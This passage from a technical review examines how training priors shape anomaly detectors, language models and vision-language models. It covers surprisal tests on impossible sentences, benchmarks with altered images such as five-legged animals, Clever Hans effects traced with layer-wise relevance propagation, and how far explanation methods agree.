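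Later work supports the view that balancing the data isn't enough. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, a study of face images also from 2024, found that when groups naturally differ in how varied they are, unfairness can stem from the algorithm alone, with no flaw in the data to correct. The amount of data may matter less than its composition. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025), a benchmark of brain scans, drastic cuts to the training data barely changed most methods' accuracy or false positive rates.

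### Retraining as a causal test

Comparing detectors that hospitals already use would give much weaker evidence. A hospital with few women in its training data may also have different scanners, older patients or a different detector, and any of these could explain a difference in false alarms. Meissen and colleagues varied the demographic shares in the training data and kept the detector, its settings, the number of training images and the test images the same. They used ten random seeds, so a lucky starting point is unlikely to explain the result. The steady rise across many shares is also more convincing than a difference between two training sets.

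Because the total number of training images was fixed, every added image of a woman replaced an image of a man, so the results don't show whether women benefit from more women in the training set or from fewer men. The measured slopes may therefore not predict what happens when a hospital adds images of women without discarding any of men. Half of the test patients were ill, far more than in a typical screening programme. The images were also reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, which removes small details that a radiologist would use.

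Retraining also tests only the part of the training prior that changes. The feature autoencoder gets its features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs, which stayed the same throughout. If those features describe men's X-rays better than women's, the effect would appear in the results from every training set, including the balanced ones. To test this, researchers would have to replace the feature network while keeping the X-rays the same.

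The experiments with artificial tables allow more control, because the researcher knows exactly how every outlier arose, but they are further from practice. The networks trained on equal numbers of normal rows and labelled outliers, whereas most detectors train only on normal examples. The 0.994 for dependence outliers also comes from test tables made by the same program as the training tables.

An outsider usually can't repeat these experiments, since they require the training data, the code and enough computing power. Detectors that take their reference set at the time of use are an exception. An auditor with a copy of FoMo-0D or PatchCore can supply a different set of normal examples and score the same inputs again without changing any weights. This measures how much the flags depend on the reference set, but not how much they depend on the pretraining data, which is artificial tables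 for FoMo-0D and ImageNet photographs for PatchCore.

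## Tests of what language and vision-language models fail to find surprising

Few auditors can retrain a large language model, so researchers test these models from outside, using inputs for which the commonly expected answer is wrong.

Many of these tests use counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ in only one feature, where one input matches common expectation and the other violates it. For example, a pair might be a picture of a dog and the same picture with a fifth leg added. If a model reports four legs for both, it gives the usual count even though the second picture contradicts it. As with the tests on foreign data, an auditor needs only the model's outputs.

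### Surprisal and the parking ticket

A sentence's total surprisal under a language model can serve as its anomaly score. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reliably give impossible events a lower probability than merely improbable ones. One of their pairs is "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is improbable, and the same sentence ending in "brake", which is impossible.

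Suppose, with invented numbers, that the words the two sentences share before the last one have a total surprisal of 40 bits. If the model gives "explorer" a probability of 1/1,048,576 and "brake" a probability of 1/65,536, the last words add 20 and 16 bits, for totals of 60 and 56. A text detector with a threshold of 58 bits would flag the possible event and miss the impossible one. This can happen even if the model gives "brake" a tiny probability, as long as "explorer" gets a smaller one.

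### Possible, typical or merely related

In most earlier tests of this kind, the possible sentence also described a typical event, so a model could pass by preferring whatever is typical. Michaelov and colleagues separated the two, and also varied whether the last word was related to the rest of the sentence. They took their sentences from experiments on how people process language. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings:

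- "doctor" is possible, typical and related to the context.
- "patient" is possible and related, but not typical.
- "guest" is possible, but neither typical nor related.
- "medication" is impossible but related.
- "stamp" is impossible and unrelated.

The impossible endings all have a lifeless thing doing something that requires a living agent.

Michaelov and colleagues report English scores for 40 base models, which are language models that haven't yet been post-trained to act as assistants. They include versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral NeMo, and the largest has 14 billion weights. A model is correct on a pair if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the worst and best models' scores on each comparison, using the example endings above to represent each type of ending.

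| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Correct, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Stamp | 95–100% |
| Doctor | Medication | 86–98% |
| Patient | Stamp | 87–99% |
| Patient | Medication | 69–79% |
| Guest | Stamp | 68–85% |
| Guest | Medication | 17–43% |

The models are nearly perfect when all three cues agree. When relatedness favours the impossible sentence and typicality doesn't help the possible one, every model scores below 50%. Each comparison has only about 150 pairs, so a model that guessed could easily score between 42% and 58%, but most results in the last row are well below 42%. In Mandarin, the equivalent scores ranged from 22% to 50%.

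Relatedness and typicality each affected accuracy in a regression that controlled for the other and for word frequency. Frequency also had a strong independent effect. Models were more accurate when the possible word was common and the impossible word was rare, even though a word's frequency has no bearing on whether the event could happen.

Michaelov and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of models whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. Outsiders can seldom compare a model before and after training in this way. Before training, the largest Pythia model was right on 44% of the doctor–stamp type of pair and 46% of the guest–medication type, roughly what guessing would produce. After training, it was right on 100% of the first type and 29% of the second. Training taught the model to separate typical events from impossible ones, but it also made the model wrong more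 often on the hardest pairs. The comparison doesn't show which texts were responsible, because the snapshots come from a single training run.

Relying on relatedness usually helps predict text, and people do something similar. In an earlier experiment, readers' expectations favoured "painting" over "toothbrush" as the next word in a sentence about someone waiting "in a long ..." at an art museum, although neither makes sense. But people who rated the English sentences found the impossible ones less plausible than the possible ones. A low surprisal for "brake" may be a reasonable estimate of how words occur together, but it is weak evidence about whether the event is possible. The study covers only one kind of impossibility, and it doesn't show how assistants respond when asked directly whether a brake can write a ticket.

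### Five-legged mammals and four-striped shoes

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and answer in text. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on a benchmark called VLMBias. For the animal pictures, they used an image generator to draw common animals from the side and then add one leg. They kept 91 animals whose extra leg was clear, 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", whereas several earlier benchmarks had put the false expectation in the question.

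All five models answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures correctly. Their average scores on the main test were much lower:

| Topic | Alteration | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | A changed element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
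| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | The well-known answer is now false | 50.9% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

The overall average was 17.05%, and 75.7% of the answers matched common expectation. The average would be 11.4% without the illusions, which raise it because half of those pictures are unaltered and a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. The models scored 23.7% on the altered illusions alone. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. The two circles actually differ in size in the altered version, but most models usually still gave the textbook answer that they are equal.

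The patterned grids test expectations that come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so no model could have memorised them from the internet, but 43% of the answers about the odd cell still matched what the surrounding cells suggested. A model can therefore miss an anomaly because of a regularity in the picture, and an auditor who attributes every wrong count to memorised facts would overlook this cause.

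Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which scored 30.7%, and Grok-4, which scored 17.7%. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from the chess pieces, where it scored 84.7%, while on the animals it scored only 4.8%. Gemini 3 Pro counted correctly on all four altered drawings in Batra's *Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (2025), which were made in December 2025. That is a very small sample, however, and the drawing of a six-legged cat carried the words "Count carefully!"

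### Newer models and smaller counts

Some VLMBias pictures are hard for other reasons. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses mostly small counts. Its 554 pairs of pictures include alterations such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels, and the viewpoint, lighting and background stay the same within each pair. Models chose between four options, which always included the true count and the usual one.

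People got 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones right. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%, respectively. The human figures are somewhat inflated because they come from majority votes of 25 people per picture, all of whom had first passed a short trial that included altered pictures, but they still show that the pictures are clear. The usual count made up 77% of the models' errors on altered pictures, compared with one-third if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

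*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a broader benchmark, PriVE-Bench, which covers missing parts, counts, fashion logos, everyday objects and brain scans. It is deliberately a stress test, because the prompt gives the common expectation before the question.

| Benchmark and date of results | Model | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias, 2025 | Average of five models | 100% | 17.05% |
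| PriVE-Bench, July 2026 | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| PriVE-Bench, July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| PriVE-Bench counting, July 2026 | Average of eight models | 83.1% | 17.0% |
| CounterCount, autumn 2026 | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| CounterCount, autumn 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Alzahrani and colleagues first posted CounterCount in May 2026, but its scores in the table come from a revision in September or later, which includes two models from that summer, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The rows don't measure progress over time, because the pictures and questions differ. The answer options probably explain little of the gap between CounterCount and VLMBias, since the CounterCount average was still 46.8% when models had to supply the number themselves. The main results of both 2026 benchmarks come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched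 off, so the same models might do better in ordinary use.

The effect of model size is unclear. In VLMBias, the 72-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected answer 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the 7-billion-weight version. In CounterCount, however, larger models usually did better, except in the Gemma 3 family.

### Perception, counting or expectation?

A model that miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog may have failed to register the fifth leg, or it may be bad at counting, so a wrong count doesn't prove that an expectation overrode the evidence. Alzahrani and colleagues reply that bad counting would scatter the errors over several numbers instead of concentrating them on the usual one. That holds for a model that tries to count and slips, but a model that can't make out the legs would also do best to answer "four", because nearly all dogs have four.

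The usual answer can be the best choice for a model with good but imperfect vision. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and a model mistakes four legs for five, or five for four, 1% of the time. False alarms then outnumber real cases by about a hundred to one, so a reading of "five" is correct only about 1% of the time. If half of the pictures were altered to show five legs, the same reading would be correct 99% of the time. A model that combines its expectations with good visual evidence in this way should change many of its answers once it learns that altered pictures are common.

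Warnings help only a little. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they could see, which raised the average score on altered images from 49.5% to 53.8%. Vo and colleagues found that telling their five models not to rely on prior knowledge added 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check added 2.7.

A much stronger hint produced mixed results. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini two correctly labeled animals, one with four legs and one with five, and told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. On the VLMBias animals, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but always answering "five" would have scored about 75%, because three-quarters of the test animals have five legs. o4-mini gave the expected count in 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but only 8.3% of its answers were correct.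 Most of its errors were other wrong numbers, which suggests that it also had trouble counting the legs.

### Evidence that the detail is available

The strongest evidence against a pure failure of perception comes from a model's internal activations. Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model in which an image encoder converts the picture into activations and a language model uses them to answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the encoder's activations. The probe was right 95.3% of the time on new pictures. The full model was right only 49.7% of the time, because it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. A probe at the language model's last layer still reached 89.1%.

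So the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but this doesn't mean the model could have used it. The probe learned from thousands of labelled examples and may have relied partly on traces of the image editing that added the leg. The full model was also right only 65.5% of the time when telling four plain rectangles from five, with no animal to suggest an answer. Poor counting therefore explains some of its errors, though its lower accuracy on animals suggests that expectation also contributes.

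CounterCount provides evidence from larger models. Attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes when a model computes its next word. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the parts to be counted received 35.2% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%. A correlation like this could arise simply because clearer parts both attract attention and are easier to count, so Alzahrani and colleagues also changed the attention directly. Before the model converts its raw attention scores z into weights, they replaced them with

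z + log α for the parts to be counted, and z + log β for the rest of the picture

where α is 2 or 3, and β is either 1, which leaves the rest unchanged, or 0, which hides it. If the relevant parts had 10% of the attention, setting α to 3 and β to 1 would raise their share to 25%. The researchers applied the change to the 5–10% of attention units that already focused most on these parts.

Across the 14 open models, this method raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.3 points, and every model improved. It added nothing to the picture, so the models must already have received some evidence they weren't using. But the gain is small, and it is an upper estimate because Alzahrani and colleagues tried 12 settings for each model and kept the best. The method also requires someone to mark the relevant parts in advance, which an anomaly detector's user can't do without knowing where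 the anomaly is.

Making the subject harder to recognise also helped. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised the average by 4.3 points. Turning on step-by-step reasoning added 3.8 points in the four models they tried. Vo and colleagues got a much larger gain by removing the background, from 17.05% to 38.1%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Removing the background takes away clues to what the subject is, but it can also make the details easier to find, so the gain may come from both weaker expectations and better perception.

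Sun and colleagues gave models crops and enlarged views of the altered part, which should help most of them if perception is the only obstacle. A crop raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points and an enlarged view raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8, but neither helped the open models on average. On counting questions, the enlarged view lowered the average across all models by 3.1 points.

### What paired images can settle

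The ordinary picture in each pair tests whether the model understands the question and can give the usual answer when it is correct. It doesn't test whether the model looked at the picture, because a model that always gives the usual count would score 100% on ordinary pictures and 0% on altered ones. On CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures but did worse on altered ones than Gemma-4-31B, which reached 64.6%, so an auditor who tested only ordinary pictures would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

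Scores on unaltered images can also show that a test is unsuitable. Some altered scans in PriVE-Bench combine a tumour from one type of MRI image with surrounding tissue from another. The models averaged 34.6% on the altered scans and only 53.4% on the unaltered ones. Because they scored poorly even without the mismatch, their low score on the altered scans is weak evidence that expectations caused their errors.

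Because the two pictures in a pair are nearly the same, a large drop in accuracy between them must come from the alteration or from editing flaws. People score almost perfectly on CounterCount, so serious flaws are unlikely there. But the pairs don't show where the expectation came from. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced specific names like "parrot" in their questions with general ones like "animal", and accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that recognising the subject in the picture triggers the usual count. Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name above the picture and accuracy fell by 4.5 points, which they take as evidence that the bias comes from text. Both could be right, since a name may add little in one set of pictures and more in another. But neither experiment changed the training data, so neither can show whether the models learned the usual counts from text or from pictures.

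Seven of the eight models Sun and colleagues tested were better at finding the difference when they saw both pictures at once, without being told which was the original. GPT-5 improved by 7.8 points, but Gemma-3-12B got worse by 8 points, and questions about missing parts became harder on average.

These benchmarks mostly measure whether an answer is correct, and a model that miscounts might still describe the animal as strange if asked. It might also represent the anomaly internally without reporting it, which researchers have studied using names a model doesn't know. But someone who relies on such a model to inspect products would still miss the anomalies it doesn't report. Missing parts are a particular concern, because the models tested in CounterCount gave the usual count for about 65% of the pictures with something removed, compared with 22–36% of those with something added.

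## Explaining which features cause a flag

A model can also get the right answer from the wrong part of its input. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, and a commission of experts vouched for the performance. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was reacting to small cues in the questioner's posture.

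In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect is a correct answer that a model reaches for an irrelevant reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many horse pictures carried a copyright tag. Test scores don't reveal this, because test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training ones and carry the same tags. A false cue can even improve the score. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), adding coughs to every recording of happy speech in a dataset raised a classifier's AUROC for happiness from 0.761 to 0.943.

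Pfungst exposed Hans by changing the conditions of the test. An auditor can do the same with a detector, but has to guess which condition to change. Explanation methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to its anomaly score, which can help the auditor choose.

### Tracing a score back to pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through a model's computation. It divides the score among the inputs of the last step, then divides each share among the inputs of the step before, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the score, at least approximately.

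Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, applied LRP to D2Neighbors, a simple detector that compares a new picture x with N training pictures u₁ to u_N, pixel by pixel:

o(x) = −(1/γ) log [ (1/N) Σ_j exp(−γ ‖x − u_j‖²) ]

Small distances dominate the sum, so the score is a soft version of the distance to the nearest training picture. The constant γ controls how soft it is. Kauffmann and colleagues set γ so that, on average, the weight was spread over the equivalent of a quarter of the training pictures.

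LRP first divides the score among the training pictures, giving most of it to the closest ones:

R_j = o(x) × exp(−γ ‖x − u_j‖²) / Σ_m exp(−γ ‖x − u_m‖²)

It then divides each R_j among the pixels, in proportion to their squared differences, and adds up the results:

R_i = Σ_j R_j × (x_i − u_ji)² / (ε + ‖x − u_j‖²)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose pictures have three pixels, and a new one differs from the first training picture by 2, 1 and 0, and from the second by 2, 0 and 2. The squared distances are 5 and 8. With γ at 0.366, the score is 6.1, of which the first training picture gets three-quarters, or 4.6, and the second 1.5. The first pixel accounts for four-fifths of the 4.6 and half of the 1.5, so its share is 4.4. The other two pixels get 0.9 and 0.8.

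The values R_j show an auditor which members of the reference set a flag depends on.

In a neural network, LRP divides the relevance R_k of each unit among the units that feed it. In the basic rule, the share of unit j is proportional to its activation a_j times the weight w_jk of the connection:

R_j = Σ_k R_k × a_j w_jk / Σ_m a_m w_mk

A unit with a relevance of 6 that receives 2 from one unit and 1 from another passes back 4 and 2.

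For an autoencoder, the explanation is the squared reconstruction error at each pixel. This error map treats the reconstruction as fixed, but changing a pixel would also change the reconstruction, so the map leaves out part of how the score depends on the input.

### Three detectors and their heatmaps

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, had already used LRP to compare a kernel density detector, an autoencoder and a deep one-class detector. They tested the detectors on corrupted handwritten digits and on MVTec AD, the collection of product photographs, which includes outlines of the defects. To find suspicious cases, they calculated a Clever Hans score, which is the detector's AUROC minus the similarity between the LRP map and the true defect.

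The autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.950 on bottles but a Clever Hans score of 0.691. It flagged one bottle with a large contamination at its centre, but the anomaly score came mostly from fine details at the edge, which the autoencoder had reconstructed poorly. The deep one-class detector flagged an open zipper mainly because of the border between the fabric and the background. The kernel density detector flagged wood with small holes mainly because of the grain.

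The problem with the wood has a mathematical explanation. In pictures with many pixels, the distances to different training pictures tend to be similar, and the kernel density score then becomes approximately

o(x) ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant

where x̄ is the average training picture. Grain lies in a different place on every board and largely disappears from the average, so the grain of any single board looks anomalous.

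The Clever Hans score should be read with caution because it penalises incomplete maps as well as wrong ones. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels and the map highlights 10 of them equally and nothing else. The cosine similarity is 0.32, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 gets a Clever Hans score of 0.63, even though every highlighted pixel belongs to the defect.

As a remedy, Kauffmann and colleagues averaged the standardised scores of the three detectors in their 2020 study. The combined detector had a lower AUROC than the deep one-class detector, but its maps overlapped more often with the real defects. They expected it to generalise better but didn't test it under changed conditions. The later study included that kind of test.

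### Splitting the explanation by frequency

A pixel map shows where the evidence is, but it can't distinguish a broad stain from fine speckle in the same place. The 2024 study therefore added a "virtual layer", which converts the picture to frequencies and immediately back. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across a picture, and high frequencies describe fine detail. The two conversions cancel out, so the score stays the same, but stopping LRP between them divides the score among frequencies.

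The conversion is the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of fixed wave patterns v_k. Write Δ for the difference between the new picture and one training picture. The squared distance is then the same whether one adds up pixels or patterns:

‖Δ‖² = Σ_i Δ_i² = Σ_k (v_k · Δ)²

Pixel i and pattern k together contribute Δ_i v_ki (v_k · Δ). With only two pixels, there are two patterns, (1, 1)/√2 for what the pixels share and (1, −1)/√2 for the contrast between them. If the differences are 3 and 1, the squared distance of 10 splits up as follows:

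| | Left pixel | Right pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequency (shared) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| High frequency (contrast) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The bottom row is the ordinary pixel explanation, and the right-hand column is the frequency explanation. For a real picture, LRP scales these contributions by R_j/(ε + ‖Δ‖²) and sums them over the training pictures.

### A change of resizing

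Kauffmann and colleagues trained a separate D2Neighbors detector on each of the 15 MVTec categories, using defect-free pictures shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged pictures that show a defect and the share of defective pictures that the detector flags. They kept the five categories with the highest F1 scores, all about 0.9 or more: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

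The pixel maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but a noticeable part of the score came from elsewhere. The frequency maps showed that much of the rest came from high-frequency detail, such as the text on a capsule, specks on a pill, the grain of wood and the bristles of a toothbrush. The defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies.

The researchers therefore changed how the photographs were resized. The original method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, copies one pixel of the large photograph for each pixel of the small one and ignores the rest, which turns fine texture into speckle. They replaced it with a better method that includes antialiasing, which averages neighbouring pixels. D2Neighbors's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The new pictures had less high-frequency noise, so their anomaly scores were lower, and many defective products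 no longer reached the threshold.

The preprint gives these average F1 scores. (The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where several of the researchers work.)

| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Old resizing, with blur | New resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, p = 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, p = 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
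| D2Neighbors, p = 4 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

D2Neighbors measures distance by raising the absolute differences between pixels to a power p. The standard version uses p = 2, and the others use p = 1 or p = 4. Suppose a defect changes one pixel by 1 and noise changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each. With p = 1, the noise contributes 10 to the distance and the defect contributes 1. With p = 2, they contribute 1 each, and with p = 4 the noise contributes only 0.01. The p = 4 version held up best after the change, though it still lost 0.08.

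PatchCore scores only the most unusual patch, but its F1 also fell, mainly because it dropped from 0.89 to 0.64 on toothbrushes. In the other four categories, it fell by at most 0.04.

To fix this, Kauffmann and colleagues trained each detector on blurred pictures and applied the same blur to all later ones. This nearly eliminated the effect of the resizing and even improved PatchCore under the old conditions. Removing high frequencies doesn't always help, though. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) removed the highest frequencies from recordings of machines and retrained a sound detector. Its AUROC rose from 0.735 to 0.768 on one group of machines but fell from 0.720 to 0.690 on another.

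The F1 of 0.92 is also less impressive than it looks. The MVTec test set for capsules has 109 defective pictures and only 23 intact ones, so flagging every picture gives an F1 of 0.905. If Kauffmann and colleagues used the whole test set, D2Neighbors's 0.91 on capsules is barely higher. The 2020 study's kernel density detector, which uses nearly the same formula, had an AUROC of 0.562 on capsules, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. There may therefore have been few correct answers to explain in that category.

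### Is the learning method to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that Clever Hans effects in detectors come less from the data than from the inductive bias of the model and the learning algorithm. In the horse classifier, by contrast, the effect came from copyright tags in the data, which the classifier learned to use.

Their best evidence comes from comparing three versions of D2Neighbors with different exponents. All three had the same training and test pictures, yet their F1 scores after the change ranged from 0.74 to 0.83. The three detectors in the 2020 study also made different mistakes on the same products.

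The 2024 study found a similar contrast between networks that learn general image features. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching different crops of the same picture, responded to the people holding fish rather than to the fish. A network with the same architecture, trained on labelled pictures, focused on the fish. The researchers then tested fish classifiers only on pictures with people in them, balanced so that a person's presence no longer predicted the species. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins and from 86.2% to 84.2% with the labelled training. However, labels are also data, so the networks differed in more than their learning method.

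The resizing experiment doesn't separate method from data either. D2Neighbors responds to speckle partly because the training pictures contain speckle, and the study's supplement describes the effect as overfitting to noise in the training data. After the resizing change, the detector compared smooth new pictures with speckled old ones. The toothbrush results suggest that this mismatch matters. Kauffmann and colleagues suspect that antialiasing weakened the thin bent bristles that PatchCore had been detecting. Yet PatchCore reached an F1 of 0.98 on the new toothbrush pictures when all pictures, including the training ones, were blurred, which should weaken thin bristles further.

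A direct test would rebuild the reference set from pictures with the new resizing and set a new threshold. The study's tables don't include this test. They also give no AUROC, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the old threshold. If all scores had dropped by the same amount, their ranking would be unchanged and a lower threshold would fix the problem. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) notes that MVTec AD 2, a newer version of the benchmark, emphasises how hard it is to maintain a threshold when factory conditions change. There is some evidence that adapting a detector with a modest amount of new data works nearly as well as using all of it. In *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025), a detector that adapted to noisy, blurred or otherwise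 altered MVTec pictures had an average AUROC of 0.913 after using 20% of them, against 0.929 with all of them.

In the same study's X-ray example, the data were more clearly a cause of the errors. Kauffmann and colleagues combined chest X-rays from one hospital, all without COVID-19, with a mixed collection from many sources. A classifier built on the features of PubMedCLIP, a medical image network, had a false positive rate of 0% on the first group and 40% on the second. Explanations showed that the network judged images similar because of text printed on them. Its training had made it sensitive to text, and this caused errors because the printed text differed between the two collections. The researchers didn't need to know where each X-ray came from to find this, which is an advantage for an outside auditor.

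The evidence supports the claim that a detector's design affects how strongly irrelevant details in the data influence its scores, which is narrower than what the researchers claim. Measuring the effects of design and training data separately would require changing the training data too, as in the retraining experiments on chest X-rays. The five categories also don't show how common the effect is, because the researchers chose categories where D2Neighbors did well.

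### Explanations that disagree

LRP requires access to a model's internals. An outsider who can only submit inputs and read scores has to use other methods. Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time and records how the score changes. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution by trying many combinations of features, and LIME fits a simple linear formula to the scores of slightly altered inputs. Different methods often give different explanations for the same flag.

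Buck and colleagues compared four methods of explaining the scores of a detector of unusual machine sounds. They divided each recording into five frequency bands, removed one band at a time and measured how much the anomaly score changed. They then checked whether each method had assigned the most relevance to the bands whose removal changed the score most. Across 14 types of machine, the average correlation was 0.88 for Occlusion and between 0.40 and 0.54 for three methods that use gradients. One of these, Grad-CAM, ranged from 0.92 on toy cars to −0.25 on toy trains. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test gives Occlusion an unfair advantage, because both work by removing parts of the input.

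In *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, Diop (2026) generated anomalies with known causes in tabular data. In the first two columns below, 1 means the explanation always ranks the responsible features above the others, and 0.5 is guessing. The last column covers 33 real datasets without known causes. It measures how quickly the anomaly score falls when typical values replace the explanation's highest-ranked features, and how quickly it recovers when the original values are restored. A random explanation gets about 0, and the maximum is 1.

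| Explanation | Features shifted separately | Correlation broken | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAND, built in | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0.629 |
| SHAP | 0.887 | 0.632 | 0.515 |
| LIME | 0.585 | 0.504 | 0.337 |
| Isolation forest, built in | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.031 |

SHAP and LIME explained the scores of WAND, Diop's own new detector, so they might rank differently on another detector. SHAP also needed 9,745 queries per explanation, which could be a problem for an auditor with limited access. The isolation forest explained its own scores, which shows that an explanation from inside the detector isn't necessarily accurate.

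WAND and SHAP did much worse when the anomaly was a broken correlation, and LIME, already weak, did no better than guessing. This may be partly because no single feature is responsible for such anomalies. An explanation that lists features one at a time can't show what is unusual about a combination, such as great height with short arms.

Results for time series vary just as widely. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared its own method with KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, on five detectors. KernelSHAP's top three candidates included less than 10% of the true causes with each detector, while the paper's method found 43% to 56%.

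An explanation can get a low score of this kind even when it represents the detector accurately. *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* points out that the detector may be at fault, because an accurate explanation of a bad detector will also miss the true cause. The labels can also be too narrow. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused failures in a data storage system and recorded 171 measurements every minute. They labelled only the measurements of the component they had broken, but a server failure disturbs measurements throughout the system. If a detector responds to those other measurements, an explanation that correctly reports this will still count as wrong.

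Researchers therefore distinguish between how well an explanation matches what the model computes, called its faithfulness, and how well it matches the true fault. Even faithfulness has several definitions, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Definitions can also conflict in PatchCore. Suppose a part has two identical scratches. If we test the first scratch by repairing it, it seems not to matter, because the second still supplies the largest distance and the score stays the same. But the score would also stay the same if we repaired only the second, so by that test the first scratch accounts for the whole score.

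A more accurate detector can be harder to explain. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary autoencoder with one trained to fill in hidden parts of its input, using both to detect faults in a wood-planing machine from its sound. The second had a slightly lower average AUROC (0.864 against 0.885), though the gap is smaller than the variation between training runs. With all six explanation methods, its explanations better matched the moments that experts had marked as faulty. The experts had marked only 46 recordings, 34 of which had the same kind of fault.

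### Judging what is relevant

No explanation method can determine whether a feature should matter. A copyright tag is irrelevant to whether a picture shows a horse, but the text on a capsule is irrelevant only if it is printed correctly. Fine bristles are noise in most toothbrush pictures, but a bent bristle is a defect. Kauffmann and colleagues could call the high frequencies irrelevant because they knew what the defects looked like, but someone looking for an unknown kind of fraud doesn't know what that fraud looks like.

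Heatmaps can also miss a model's sensitivity to geometric changes, as *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes. If a detector flags a screw because it lies at an unusual angle, the map may highlight the whole screw, which looks reasonable but doesn't show that the angle caused the flag.

Vision-language models can explain a flag in words, which are easier to read than a heatmap but still need checking. In *AnomalyJev* (2026), people rated such explanations for accuracy and completeness. Models built for anomaly detection had no consistent advantage over general ones. AnomalyGPT, one of the specialized models, ranked first for accuracy largely because its explanations follow a template and rarely include details that could be wrong. A sentence such as "an anomaly at the left of the image" can be true without telling an inspector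 what is wrong with the product. The ratings also measure how well an explanation matches the image, so even an accurate and complete explanation may not give the reason the model flagged the image.

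## Signals of unfamiliarity inside language models

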